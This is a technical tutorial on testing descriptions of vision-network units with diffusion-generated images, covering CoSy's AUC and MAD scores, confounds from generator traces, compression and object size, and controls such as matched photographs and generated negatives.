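# Controls for distribution shift when testing descriptions of vision units on generated images

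## How descriptions are tested on generated images, and what can distort the result

Interpretability research studies how neural networks work inside, partly by describing in words what their components respond to. For example, a researcher who sees that one component of an image classifier gives high values for ladybirds, dice and dalmatians might hypothesize that it responds to polka dots. A common way to test this is to generate images of polka dots with a generative model and check whether the component activates on them. This is easy to do and works for almost any phrase. But the test images differ from ordinary photographs both in containing polka dots and in being generated, and either difference could cause a high activation.

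### Units, activations and descriptions

Researchers call the component under test a unit. The simplest unit is a single neuron or a channel of a convolutional network (a filter applied at every position of the image). *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) defines a unit more broadly, as any function that turns an input into one number. This includes directions in a layer's activation space and the features of sparse autoencoders, which are auxiliary networks that re-express a layer's activity as a combination of many rarely active features.

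A test needs one number per image, and a channel gives a whole grid of them, one for each position. The usual remedy is to average over the grid. For a map of width w and height h,

$$a(x) = \frac{1}{w\,h}\sum_{k,l} f_{k,l}(x)$$

where f is the unit's map for image x. The result, a(x), is the unit's activation. Averaging has a side effect that returns below: a polka-dot tie in the corner of a photograph moves the average much less than a polka-dot fabric that fills the frame.

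A description is a short text that names the visual concept a unit responds to. Older methods chose it from a fixed list of labels for which annotated images already existed. Newer ones combine labels with AND, OR and NOT, or write free text. Most of them start from the photographs that activate the unit most, and many errors come from this. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (Bouanani, Berend and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a unit that responds to cartons but is labeled "cat", because cats often sit in cartons in photographs.

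So the description needs to be tested on new images of the concept. ImageNet, the standard dataset of labelled object photographs, has a class that supplies images for "dalmatian". But free-text methods often produce phrases like "curly dense coat" or "table-based exercise", for which nobody has collected images. Kopf, Bommer and colleagues (2024) cite this lack of natural data as their reason for generating the test images in *CoSy*.

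### Text-to-image diffusion models

The generator is usually a diffusion model. In training, as described in *RAIGen* (2026), Gaussian noise is gradually added to a real image until only noise remains, and a neural network learns to predict the added noise. To generate an image, the sampler starts from random noise and repeatedly removes part of what the network estimates to be noise until a clean image is left. Different random starts give different images for the same prompt, so one description can yield as many test images as the available compute allows.

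Stable Diffusion and related models denoise a compressed grid of numbers, called a latent, rather than the pixels themselves. The grid is much smaller than the image, and a decoder expands the finished grid into a picture. The prompt influences the image through cross-attention, which lets each position in the grid use information from the words of the text. Many systems also use classifier-free guidance. *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models* (2026) explains that this method runs the denoiser both with the prompt and without it. The sampler then exaggerates the difference between the two estimates, which pulls the image towards the prompt but usually reduces variety.

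### The CoSy procedure

CoSy (Concept Synthesis) has become the standard form of the test. Kopf and colleagues insert the description into the prompt "realistic photo of a close up of [concept]" and generate 50 images with the open model Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL). They run these images through the network under study and record the unit's activation on each, which gives a set A₁ of m = 50 activations. They do the same with a control set of natural photographs, normally the validation images of the dataset the network was trained on. For an ImageNet classifier, these are 50,000 photographs in 1,000 classes, which give a set A₀ of n = 50,000 activations.

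Two formulas compare the sets. The first is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUC:

$$\mathrm{AUC} = \frac{1}{n\,m}\sum_{a\in A_0}\sum_{b\in A_1}\mathbf{1}[a<b]$$

The sum runs over every pair of one control photograph and one generated image (2.5 million pairs in the ImageNet case) and counts those in which the generated image has the higher activation. AUC is therefore the probability that a randomly chosen generated image activates the unit more than a randomly chosen control photograph. A value of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means chance. Only the order of the activations matters, so one extreme value barely changes the score. The formula as written counts ties as losses, so a sparse feature that stays at exactly zero on both sets would score 0 instead of 0.5.

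The mean activation difference, or MAD, keeps the size of the effect:

$$\mathrm{MAD} = \frac{\bar{A}_1-\bar{A}_0}{s_0},\qquad s_0=\sqrt{\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{a\in A_0}(a-\bar{A}_0)^2}$$

A MAD of 4 means that a unit's average activation on the concept images is higher than its average on the control photographs by four times the standard deviation across those photographs. If the unit's activation hardly varies across the control photographs, that standard deviation is small, so a small absolute shift gives a large score.

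Kopf and colleagues scored descriptions for 50 units in the second-to-last layer of ResNet50, a convolutional classifier. Descriptions from INVERT, which builds them from dataset labels, averaged an AUC of 0.96 and a MAD of 4.62. Descriptions from MILAN, which writes captions, did no better than chance, averaging an AUC of 0.44 and a MAD of −0.08.

Both formulas often fail to penalize descriptions that are too narrow, a bias that would remain even if generated images were indistinguishable from photographs. Oikarinen and colleagues took correct descriptions of units, deleted half of the concept labels at random to imitate a description that is too narrow, and checked whether the score fell. It fell for 99% of units under plain correlation, 60% under MAD (in their version, which doesn't divide by the standard deviation), and 53% under inverse AUC, where they list CoSy's score. For a unit that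 responds to all cats, "black cat" can thus score as well as "cat". They argue that tests on generated images can't avoid this bias, because the prompts are the only labels and nobody marks the control photographs that also contain the concept.

### Other scores and what they compare

Several newer methods score descriptions in a similar way, but they do not all compare the generated images with the same thing. Similar names make these differences easy to miss.

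*LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) uses generated images to search for a description. A language model proposes a phrase, SDXL draws five images of it, and the unit's mean activation on those images is the score. The language model then receives all the scores so far and proposes another phrase, repeating this ten times. The search has no control set. The researchers say they avoid AUC and MAD at this stage because both need one, and because AUC often saturates and stops separating good descriptions from better ones. The final evaluation does use CoSy's AUC and MAD, with natural photographs as controls, and adds a correlation computed on photographs alone.

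Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, replace the control group with a threshold. They find the activation that only the top 1% of photographs in a probe set exceed, and report the share of generated images above it, which they call the activation rate. For one unit in ResNet-18, "curly dense coat" reached 0.98 and "small round beards" 0.26, and they took the lower figure as a sign that the second description may be wrong. A random photograph from the probe set passes the threshold one time in a hundred, so even 0.26 is far above what photographs give. Whether it is above what unrelated generated images give is another matter, and the activation rate has no term for that. (*Letting the neural code speak* (2026) also sets its thresholds by percentiles of natural-image responses, in work on models of monkey visual neurons.)

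Bouanani and colleagues report the unit's mean activation on generated images as a fraction of its maximum on a probing dataset, along with an AUC comparing the generated images with random images from a background dataset. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) compares generated images with other generated images, scoring a label by where the unit's mean activation for it falls between the lowest and highest means across all labels. *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models* (2024) also compares generated images with each other, choosing one of several candidate descriptions by the unit's activations on images generated from each.

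| Score | Computed on generated images | Comparison set |
|---|---|---|
| Kopf and colleagues, AUC and MAD | Order and mean of activations | Validation photographs from the network's own dataset |
| Zaigrajew and colleagues, search | Mean activation over five images | None; descriptions compete with each other |
| Zaigrajew and colleagues, evaluation | CoSy's AUC and MAD | ImageNet or Places365 validation photographs |
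| Ji and colleagues, activation rate | Share of images above a threshold | Top 1% of activations on ImageNet validation or Places365 test photographs |
| Bouanani and colleagues, mean activation | Mean divided by a maximum | The single highest activation in the probing dataset |
| Bouanani and colleagues, AUC | Order of activations | Random images from a background dataset |
| *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* | Mean, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1 | Generated images of all the labels in use |

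Places365, which appears twice in the table, is a dataset of scenes such as kitchens and canyons, where ImageNet has mostly objects.

### Traces of the generator

A control set of photographs is not enough when testing a description on generated images, because the two kinds of image differ in more than the concept. Whatever they depict, they also differ in texture, in frequency content and in how software has stored and resized them. For example, a decoder that expands a small latent grid cannot restore everything at the scale of single pixels. *Order within Chaos* (2026) derives from this limit a loss of high-frequency variation, such as the noise of a camera sensor.

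File handling can affect the result as much as the generator does. Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues (2024), in *Fake or JPEG?*, looked at datasets for training detectors of generated images and found that most stored the photographs as JPEG files of many sizes and the generated images as uncompressed PNG files of a few fixed sizes. To test whether detectors had learned to rely on compression, they took uncompressed photographs of faces and compressed them step by step. A ResNet50 detector classed 80.4% of the uncompressed photographs as natural, 94.8% after light compression and 100% after heavy compression. Every image was a photograph, so compression alone changed the detector's results. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) found a similar problem in one corpus of faces, where all the real images it sampled shared one compression table and all the synthetic ones shared another, so the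 table alone was enough to tell them apart.

Unlike ordinary object classifiers, these detectors were rewarded in training for finding such differences. The experiment therefore shows that a standard network can pick up the signal, but leaves open whether a given unit does. Unless the experimenter removes them, the differences are also present in a CoSy-style test, which compares ImageNet photographs, stored as JPEG files of many sizes, with newly generated images of one fixed size. Ordinary classifiers do respond differently to real and generated images, though not always in the same direction. Kopf and colleagues saw slightly higher activations on generated images in output units, while *Do CNNs Internally Represent Real and Fake Images Differently?* (2026) reported lower activations in hidden units.

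When Zaigrajew and colleagues ran their search with a different generator, FLUX, the search's AUC on the CoSy benchmark fell but stayed above that of the rival methods. The two versions did about equally well on the evaluation that uses only photographs, so some of the original CoSy score came from searching and testing with the same generator.

### Wrong or missing content

A generated image may not show the concept in the description. MILAN's descriptions include "white areas" and "nothing", and it is hard to think of a prompt that would produce a useful picture of nothing. Kopf and colleagues suspect that phrases like these contributed a good deal to MILAN's low scores. They add that the difficulty also reflects poorly on the descriptions, since people ought to be able to understand them. That is a fair criticism of their usefulness, but a unit could still reasonably respond to white areas.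 A low score may mean that the description is false or that the generator failed to draw the concept, and the experimenter has to look at the images to tell which. Zaigrajew and colleagues had the same problem with "weighted axis", which their generator could not render.

### Unusual presentation

Even a correctly drawn concept may be centred, close up, well lit and in its most typical form, a combination that is rare in photographs. CoSy's template specifies a close-up. Kopf and colleagues chose it because it suited ImageNet's object photographs, and switched to "photo of [concept]" for scenes. If a unit's activation is averaged over positions, a close-up of polka dots is close to the best case, while a polka-dot tie in the corner of a photograph may barely activate the unit. Zaigrajew and colleagues vary the presentation by using prompts that pick at random from four camera angles and three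 kinds of lighting.

Better generators do not necessarily help, because their images can be less varied. *ACVA-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for depicting abstract concepts, found that GPT-Image-2 scored highest for depicting the concept adequately and lowest for variety. Of its 150 sets of images, 112 fell into the low-diversity group. That figure may not carry over to concrete features such as polka dots, since the benchmark tests concepts such as "tradition" and "good fortune". Still, fifty images that repeat one prototype hold much less information than fifty photographs from different cameras, and a standard error that treats them as independent samples of the concept will be too small.

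### Four cells

All of this fits a design with two factors, the kind of image and whether it contains the concept. Each symbol below is the unit's mean activation on one group of images.

| | Concept present | Concept absent |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs | R+ | R− |
| Generated images | G+ | G− |

For the polka-dot unit, R+ comes from photographs with polka dots, R− from photographs without them, G+ from generated images with them, and G− from images that the same generator made in the same way but without dots. The CoSy contrast is approximately G+ minus R−. It is not exact because the control set contains a few photographs of the concept, but Kopf and colleagues got very similar scores when they removed the target class.

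Adding and subtracting G− splits the contrast in two:

$$G^{+}-R^{-} = (G^{+}-G^{-}) + (G^{-}-R^{-})$$

The first bracket is the concept effect, the difference in the unit's response between generated images with and without polka dots. The second is the source effect, the difference between generated and real images when none has polka dots. A test that measures only the left-hand side cannot separate the two effects. In the worst case, the concept effect is zero and every description scores well because the unit reacts to some texture that the decoder leaves in every generated image.

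The equation is true by arithmetic, but its brackets isolate the effects of the concept and the source only under two conditions. The images behind G+ and G− must differ only in the concept, and those behind G− and R− must differ only in the source. If the generated images without dots are all landscapes and the photographs are all portraits, the second bracket mixes the effect of the source with that of the subject.

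MAD splits in the same way, because it divides the whole contrast by one constant, the standard deviation over the control images. AUC does not, because it depends on ranks rather than means, but it has the same problem. Generated images that contain no polka dots will still give an AUC above 0.5 if they outrank most photographs.

What the experimenter usually wants to know is R+ minus R−, the concept effect in photographs. It need not equal the concept effect in generated images, and the gap between them is the interaction:

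$$I = (G^{+}-G^{-}) - (R^{+}-R^{-})$$

When I is zero, polka dots raise the activation by the same amount in both kinds of image. A positive value means that the generated images exaggerate the effect, as one would expect if the unit needs large, clean, centred dots. A negative value means that they understate it, for instance because the unit depends on fine detail that the decoder has smoothed away. Substituting the interaction into the earlier equation gives

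$$G^{+}-R^{-} = (R^{+}-R^{-}) + (G^{-}-R^{-}) + I$$

so the usual contrast misses the quantity of interest by the source effect plus the interaction.

Subtracting G− from G+ removes some distortions but not others. Traces that the generator leaves on all its images, dotted or not, shift both values equally and cancel, as long as they simply add to the activation. An unusual presentation cancels only if the images without the concept share it, and even then it can change how strongly the unit responds to the dots, which affects the interaction. When the generator fails to draw the polka dots, images without them end up in G+, and subtraction can't correct for this.

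CoSy leaves two cells empty, G− and R+. G− is easy to fill because the generator is already running. R+ is harder, because the images were generated in the first place to make up for a shortage of photographs of the concept. Without R+, the interaction can't be computed, and even a clean difference between G+ and G− is evidence only about generated images.

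## Matching generated images to real photographs

Once the experimenter has photographs of the concept to fill R+, they can be compared directly with the generated images in G+. From the definitions above, the difference between the two means is

$$G^{+}-R^{+} = (G^{-}-R^{-}) + I$$

This is the error of the usual contrast, provided that the two sets differ in little besides their source. Matching removes as many other differences as possible, first through the prompt and then through file handling.

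### Matching by class name or by one photograph

The looser method matches by class name. The experimenter takes the photographs labelled "dalmatian", prompts a generator with "photo of a dalmatian" and compares the two groups. The generator determines everything the label leaves open, such as the number of dogs, the background, the light and the distance to the camera. Individual photographs have no matching generated image, so the experimenter can compare only group averages.

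The tighter method is to write a separate prompt for each photograph. In *Do CNNs Internally Represent Real and Fake Images Differently?*, each prompt gave one photograph's scene label and listed the objects that annotators had marked in it. Such a list specifies which objects are in the scene but not their number, size or position. The paper names style, lighting, composition and scene complexity as differences that may remain. The prompts probably add to these differences because they also call for natural lighting, high detail and sharp focus, and many photographs have none of these.

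A caption can contain more information than a list. In *When Pretty Isn't Useful*, Adamkiewicz, Moser and colleagues (2026) had a language model describe the background, the foreground and all visible objects of each photograph in two or three sentences. They put the class name before each caption in case the caption omitted it. They also generated images from class names alone with the same 13 generators, so their results directly compare matching by caption with matching by class name.

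Researchers trained classifiers on generated images of 200 ImageNet classes and tested them on photographs, to find out whether generated images can replace photographs as training data. They also measured coverage, the share of photographs that have at least one generated image nearby in the embedding space of CLIP, a model trained to match images with text. Captions raised coverage considerably. They also helped classifiers given only depth maps, which keep shapes and layout but remove texture. Classifiers given only patches of 9 by 9 pixels, which had to rely on texture, gained very little.

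Better captions are unlikely to close that gap, since part of it comes from the decoder. Adamkiewicz and colleagues passed real photographs through the encoders and decoders of three generators, without text, and trained classifiers on the results. Accuracy on unaltered photographs fell only from 73% to about 70%. When they kept only the images' high frequencies, it fell from 52% to about 37%. This suggests that captions will match generated images to photographs fairly well for units that respond to objects or layouts, but much less well for units that respond to fur or the weave of a fabric.

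| Prompt built from | What the text fixes | What it leaves to the generator |
|---|---|---|
| Class name | The main object or scene | Other objects, background, colour, light, viewpoint, object size, texture |
| Object list of one photograph | The scene type and the objects in it | Number, size and position of objects, colour, light, style, texture |
| Caption of one photograph | Objects, background and rough arrangement | Exact size and position, camera properties, fine texture |

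Matching can also start from the generated images. *BIAS-ID* (Ricker, Fischer and Quiring, 2026) describes a method that finds similar photographs for them by reverse image search. This could help with phrases for which nobody has labelled photographs, though someone then has to check that the photographs show the concept. Giving the generator the photograph itself produces a closer match than any text can, but it has its own problems, discussed under regeneration.

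### Choosing concepts and writing prompts

The procedure starts with concepts that have labelled photographs. If the description under test has none, as with "curly dense coat", a related concept that does, such as a breed of poodle, can at least show how strongly the unit reacts to whether an image is generated or real. This is a judgement about good practice, and it leaves open how far the result applies to the original description.

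The prompt and the label must mean the same thing, and using the class name as the prompt does not ensure this. Marwood, Baluja and Alon (2023), in *Diversity and Diffusion*, prompted Stable Diffusion 1.5 with ImageNet's class names. ImageNet's "drake" is a duck, but the model generated images of the musician. ImageNet's photographs for "whiskey jug" are nearly all of clay jars with distinctive labels, a much narrower category than the words suggest. Class names that list several synonyms produced images with several copies of the object.

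To find such cases, they generated 50 images for each of the 1,000 classes, ran an ImageNet classifier on them, checked the 300 classes with the lowest accuracy by hand, and reworded 105. The classifier's accuracy on generated images rose from 68.5% to 72.2%, still below its 80.8% on photographs, so ambiguous names explained only part of the gap. An experimenter with ten concepts can skip the classifier and look at the images.

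The prompt wording around the concept also matters. The usual starting point is the check Kopf and colleagues ran for CoSy in 2024, which tested five prompts with two generators, SDXL and Stable Cascade, on 50 random ImageNet classes with 50 images per class. They measured the cosine similarity of CLIP embeddings between generated images and photographs of the same class, and among the generated images.

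| Prompt | SDXL and photographs | Stable Cascade and photographs | Among SDXL images | Among Stable Cascade images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "a [concept]" | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.93 |
| "a painting of [concept]" | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| "photo of [concept]" | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| "realistic photo of [concept]" | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| "realistic photo of a close up of [concept]" | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.89 | 0.94 |

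Kopf and colleagues chose the close-up prompt with SDXL because its images came closest to the photographs. Its lead over "photo of" is only 0.01, while the standard deviation across classes is about 0.08. The close-up prompt also gave the least varied SDXL images, with a similarity to one another of 0.89 against 0.84. "Photo of" looks like the better choice for a test that should predict how a unit behaves on ordinary photographs. Stable Cascade's images were less varied than SDXL's with every prompt.

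To judge whether a similarity of 0.72 is high or low, readers need to know how similar two photographs of the same class are to each other, a baseline that any experimenter can compute. High CLIP similarity also doesn't guarantee similarity in the network under test. CLIP learned from captions, so its embeddings favour what captions mention, while a unit may respond to a texture that no caption would name. Kopf and colleagues also computed LPIPS, a distance based on the features of an image classifier, and for SDXL it barely separated the close-up prompt (0.72) from the painting prompt (0.73). LPIPS compares images position by position and may be a poor measure for two different scenes. Still, the small gap shows how much the result depends on the network used to compute it. A better check is to repeat the comparison with the activations of the tested layer.

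### Using several seeds and more than one generator

A seed fixes the random noise from which the generator starts. Kopf and colleagues repeated their test with ten seeds for six classes, and the AUC hardly varied, averaging 0.998 with a standard deviation of 0.0007. Scores that close to 1 have little room to vary, so the check is weaker evidence about units with middling scores. More importantly, all the seeds use the same generator and prompt, so if the generator nearly always puts dalmatians on lawns, changing the seed will rarely change the background.

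Image generators differ in the colours, backgrounds and lighting they produce by default. *DefaultShift* (Yin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared 14 pairs of generators, each a slow model and a faster one meant to replace it. Both models in a pair received simple prompts for 48 objects, such as "a photo of a car", and a vision-language model (which answers questions about images) labelled the main colour in each result. The study then measured what share of the colour distribution would have to move for the two models to match, after subtracting the difference expected by chance. Compared with SDXL, this share was about 5% for the fast model LCM and 25% for SDXL-Turbo. SDXL-Turbo produced fewer grey objects and more warm-coloured ones than SDXL, while the fast version of FLUX differed from its slow version in the opposite direction. Backgrounds and lighting shifted less than colour, and the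 results for viewpoint were inconclusive.

So an experimenter who switches to a fast model to save computing time may also change the colours of the test images. If the unit responds partly to colour, its score will change too. When Yin and colleagues named the colour in the prompt, the colour difference shrank by 74% to 90%. It makes sense to name any attribute that could plausibly drive the unit, and to take its values from the matched photographs. Because Yin and colleagues compared generators only with each other, their results can't show which is closest to real photographs.

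Newer generators produce too little variety for ordinary objects as well as for abstract concepts. When Adamkiewicz and colleagues used class names as prompts, classifiers trained on images from newer generators were less accurate on photographs, even though those generators followed prompts better. Many of the newer generators produced tight clusters of attractive, similar images that missed much of the real distribution. Classifiers trained on photographs still recognized these images easily. In unit testing, such easy, typical examples can therefore give a high G+ even when the unit misses many real instances of the concept. Detailed captions helped most for the generators that had done worst with class names. The study covered only openly available models, the latest from 2025.

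Experimenters can control some of the variety in generated images, for instance by adjusting the strength of classifier-free guidance. Marwood and colleagues measured variety as the average squared distance of a class's images from their centre in CLIP's embedding space. At the default guidance of 7.5, the generated images had 41% of the variety of ImageNet photographs and looked professionally lit and heavily saturated. Lowering guidance to 2.5 raised the variety to 69%. Giving every image its own prompt, with random words for things like size, position and exposure, brought it to 84%.

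The more varied images were also harder to recognize. An ImageNet classifier recognized 72% of the images at the default setting, 59% at the lower guidance and 51% with the random prompts, compared with 81% of the photographs. So some of the extra variety probably came from images that no longer showed the concept clearly. The aim is to come close to the variety of the photographs, and past some point more variety makes the match worse. The number of denoising steps should also stay fixed, since *CO-SPY* (2025) reports that changing it affects how well detectors identify images as generated.

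Two generators from different families, with different decoders, are a sensible minimum. Their results should stay separate because an average can hide disagreement. In *How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?*, Zhou and Wang (2026) tested one detection score on seven generators and got an overall AUC of 0.69 for telling generated images from photographs. The AUC for individual generators ranged from 0.41 to 0.93, so for some generators the score tended to rank photographs as more likely to be generated than the generated images. A unit's source effect could likewise change sign between generators.

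### Checking that the concept is present

Before measuring activations, the experimenter has to check that the generated images show the concept. An object detector works for common objects, a vision-language model can answer a question like "Does this image contain polka dots?", and people can judge anything visible. The photographs should get the same check, because their dataset labels are sometimes wrong and checking only the generated images would give G+ cleaner examples than R+.

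Automatic checks are useful but need some human labels to calibrate them. Yin and colleagues tested a vision-language model on 1,000 images, and its labels matched human labels in 90% of the clear cases. Its accuracy was three percentage points lower on images from the fast models that shifted most than on images from the reference models, with a confidence interval from eight points lower to two points higher. They correctly conclude that this is no evidence that the source affects the labels, but a drop of several points remains possible. All their images were generated, so an experimenter comparing generated images with photographs should have people label a sample from each source, ideally without telling them which is which.

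Two precautions follow from general experimental reasoning. The network under test should not filter the generated images, because it would tend to keep those that strongly activate its own units. A closely related network carries the same risk. The experimenter should also report how many images failed the check, because if a generator produces the concept in only 30 of 100 attempts, the images that pass may be unusually simple cases. The experimenter should also remove any photograph whose generated partner failed from the matched set.

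### File format, resolution and cropping

Real and generated images with the same content can still differ as files, a problem studied most in research on detecting generated images. *Reduce the Artifacts Bias for More Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026) lists differences that can let a detector separate the two sets without finding any trace of a generator: content, image size, aspect ratio, compression format, preprocessing, collection procedures and class size. The list works equally well as a checklist for R+ and G+.

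Besides the compression problem, Grommelt and colleagues found that the real and generated images differed in size. Most ImageNet photographs in their dataset measured around 450 by 450 pixels, while the generators produced squares of 128, 256, 512 or 1,024 pixels. A network that takes inputs of 224 by 224 therefore resizes the two kinds of image by different factors, and resizing leaves traces. To test whether detectors used these differences, the team sorted photographs by size. Detectors tended to make more mistakes on photographs about as large as the generated images they were trained on, so the detectors had partly learned to recognize size.

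As a remedy, they kept only photographs saved at JPEG quality 96 (the most common setting in ImageNet) with both sides between 450 and 550 pixels. They compressed the 512-pixel generated images at the same quality and took equal numbers of both kinds from each class. They then cropped every image to its central 450 pixels and resized it to 224. ResNet50 detectors trained on this set averaged 82.7% accuracy across generators, up from 71.7% with the original training set, although the new set had less than a quarter as many images.

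Compressing the generated images to match the photographs has since become common. *A Bias-Free Training Paradigm for More General AI-generated Image Detection* (2024) uses a quality close to that of the photographs, and *Where Detectors Fail* (2026) uses quality 96. Zhou and Wang instead re-encode everything at quality 95. All files then share the same last step, but the photographs have been compressed twice and the generated images once. Grommelt and colleagues point out that a second JPEG compression changes an image further, so compressing only the generated images is the closer match. The match can't be perfect, because diffusion models trained on JPEG files learn to imitate compression artifacts, which are therefore in the generated images before they are saved.

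Zhou and Wang's audit also found that resizing affected detection scores far more than re-encoding did. Before they re-encoded the files, heavy compression seemed to improve one score's AUC from 0.740 to 0.762, which makes little sense. With a common encoding, the improvement halved, and what was left came almost entirely from one generator. On images without heavy compression, re-encoding changed the overall AUCs by only about 0.01. In contrast, cropping images at their original resolution instead of resizing them to 512 pixels lowered one score's AUC from 0.91 to 0.53 for the generator BigGAN and raised it from 0.83 to 0.99 for Midjourney. Cropping the images with two different scripts is therefore probably a bigger problem than mismatched JPEG quality.

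A file's extension is not reliable evidence of its compression history. Ricker and colleagues had to drop one set of generated images from their evaluation because its PNG files contained images that had already been compressed as JPEGs. They also found that WebP, another compression format, affected several detectors more than JPEG did, so describing a file only as "compressed" is not precise enough.

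It is less certain whether all this affects an ordinary classifier. Ricker and colleagues argue that a well-trained object recognizer should identify a cow whether or not the image has been compressed. That is reasonable for the network's final output, but units inside it may be more sensitive. In *Do CNNs Internally Represent Real and Fake Images Differently?*, compressing photographs to JPEG quality 70 changed the activations of some strongly activated hidden units, but did not reproduce the full difference between real and generated images. The experimenter can test a unit in minutes by compressing and resizing the photographs and measuring how much its activation changes.

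These steps should remove differences in file handling but keep the generator's own effects on the image, which are part of the source effect. Some of those effects will remain in any case. *How Noise Benefits AI-generated Image Detection* (2025) cites evidence that real and generated images can still differ in their frequencies after pixel-level alignment. Heavy compression would hide more of these differences, as *CO-SPY* shows for high frequencies, but it would also destroy fine detail that the unit may depend on. It is better to match the photographs' existing compression quality.

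### Object size

Objects can appear at different sizes in images that have the same dimensions. Suppose a unit's activation map is 1 wherever there are polka dots and 0 everywhere else. If dots fill 60% of a generated close-up and 15% of a photograph, the average activations are 0.60 and 0.15. The generated image scores four times as high, even though the unit responds to dots the same way in both images.

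An object detector or segmentation model can measure how much of each image the concept fills. The experimenter can then crop the photographs, select generated images with a similar range of object sizes, or compare only images within the same size band. Cropping must come before the final resizing, and it enlarges any blur and compression marks along with the object, so selection is safer when there are enough images. The argument for matching object size comes from the arithmetic of averaging, and the size of the effect on real units has not been measured.

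### CoSy's comparison of real and generated images

Kopf and colleagues compared responses to generated images and photographs in four ImageNet classifiers (ResNet18, DenseNet161, GoogLeNet and the vision transformer ViT-B/16), using 50 classes for each. For every class, they measured the activation of its output unit on 50 generated images and on photographs of the same class. The median difference was positive in all four networks, with slightly higher activations on the generated images. Because zero lay within one standard deviation, they called the difference small and concluded that the networks respond similarly to both.

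The result is reassuring for output units but supports little beyond that. An output unit for coffee mugs is trained to give a high value to every mug, whatever the lighting, background or image quality. A hidden unit has no such target and may respond to the textures that a decoder changes. People mostly want descriptions of hidden units, since an output unit already has a class name. The lower hidden-layer activations found in 2026 suggest that the result does not carry over to hidden units.

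The standard deviation is also the wrong measure for judging whether the two sources are equivalent. It describes how much the difference varies from class to class, and it does not shrink as the number of classes grows, whereas the standard error of the average difference does. With 50 independent classes, the standard error is the standard deviation divided by about 7. An average difference of half a standard deviation would then be 3.5 standard errors from zero, which would be strong evidence of a real difference even though zero is well within one standard deviation of the average. To show equivalence, the experimenter has to decide in advance how large a difference would matter, then show that the whole confidence interval for the average difference is within that limit in either direction.

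A small average difference can also hide large differences for single units, if generated images raise some activations and lower others. The generated images in this comparison were matched to photographs only by class name, and the prompt specified close-ups. The close-ups may have raised activations while the generator's smoother textures lowered them, so that two larger effects mostly cancelled. Repeating the test with one caption per photograph and similar object sizes would help separate these effects.

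## Generated images without the described concept

Matching shows how much activations differ between generated and photographed polka dots, but not how much of either activation is due to the dots. To measure that, the experimenter needs generated images without dots (the G− cell), made with the same prompt template, settings and file handling as the polka-dot images. More control photographs can't replace these images because they don't come from the generator. A unit that responds only to traces of the generator will have about the same activation on generated images with and without dots.

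A control can easily fail to account for incidental properties of generated images. *Letting the neural code speak* shifted, rotated and rescaled each generated image and kept the best version, which raises the score whatever the image shows. As a control, it put randomly selected photographs through the same procedure, aiming to rule out both the effect of the procedure and incidental properties of generated images. The photographs can rule out the effect of the procedure, but not the incidental properties, because they lack the generator's traces.

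### A worked example

Suppose the four cell means for the polka-dot unit are R− = 0.20, R+ = 1.00, G− = 0.60 and G+ = 0.90, and the standard deviation over the control photographs is 0.40. The usual MAD compares G+ with R−. With G− available, the experimenter can split it into the concept effect and the source effect:

$$\frac{0.90-0.20}{0.40}=1.75=\underbrace{\frac{0.90-0.60}{0.40}}_{0.75}+\underbrace{\frac{0.60-0.20}{0.40}}_{1.00}$$

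Using generated images accounts for more than half of the score. A false description, whose images activate the unit no more than the negatives do, would still get a MAD of about 1.00.

The concept effect in photographs is (1.00 − 0.20) / 0.40 = 2.00. The usual MAD of 1.75 is fairly close only because two errors nearly cancel. The source effect adds 1.00, and the generated images understate the effect of the dots by 1.25. Matching would not have exposed the problem either, since G+ and R+ differ by only 0.10.

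Both parts should be divided by the same standard deviation. Generated negatives may vary less than photographs, and if their standard deviation were 0.20, dividing by it would double the concept effect to 1.50 without any change in the unit. AUC doesn't split into parts, so the experimenter can report one value for concept images against generated negatives and another for generated negatives against photographs.

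### Unrelated images, replacements and near misses

Nearly every possible image lacks polka dots, so the experimenter has to choose which of these images to generate. That choice determines which rival descriptions of the unit the test can rule out.

Unrelated images show something other than the described concept, such as a red bus. They rule out the rival explanation that the unit responds to generated images. Captions of randomly chosen control photographs make good prompts, because G− and R− then match in content and the difference between them is almost purely a source effect. Generating one image for each of many captions is better than generating many images for one caption, since fifty pictures of buses would mostly measure how the unit responds to buses.

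Replacement images keep the scene and change only the concept. For example, an experimenter can replace an image of a woman in a polka-dot dress with one of a similar woman in a plain dress, either by changing one phrase of the prompt and keeping the seed, or by altering the finished image with an editing model. If the unit's activation drops, the dress, the woman and the background can't explain the original response.

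Near misses lack the concept but share a colour, a texture or a usual context with it. For polka dots, striped fabric has the same repetition and contrast, and coins on a dark table have the same round shapes. Context matters most when the generator always supplies it. The prompt "person surfing" will nearly always produce waves, so a unit that responds to waves will pass the test unless the test includes images of waves without a surfer.

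| Generated negative | Example for "polka dots" | Rivals it rules out | Rivals that remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated image | A red bus | Generated images in general | Fabric, dresses, round shapes, repeated patterns |
| Replacement | The same scene with a plain dress | The dress, the person, the background | Round shapes, repeated patterns, strong contrast |
| Near miss | Striped fabric; coins on a dark table | Repeated patterns; round shapes | Shared properties that nobody thought to test |

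The clearest evidence that the harder negatives matter comes from neuroscience. In *From Activation to Specificity*, Golbari, Wasserman and colleagues (2026) looked for voxels (small volumes of brain tissue measured by a scanner) that respond to particular visual concepts. For each of 260 concepts, a language model proposed ten related concepts and wrote ten prompts for each, and a generator drew the images. For "human hands", the related concepts could include human legs and robot hands. An editing model also removed or replaced the concept in a sample of the images showing it, making up to ten different edits per image. A network trained on brain scans then predicted each voxel's response.

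Over 70% of the findings based on strong activation alone failed when the researchers compared the concept images with these negatives. In the voxels selected by activation alone, images of the top 50 concepts had an average activation score of 2.76. On average, they scored only 0.08 higher than the strongest related images, and 0.44 higher than the strongest edits. The related images were therefore a harder test than the edits.

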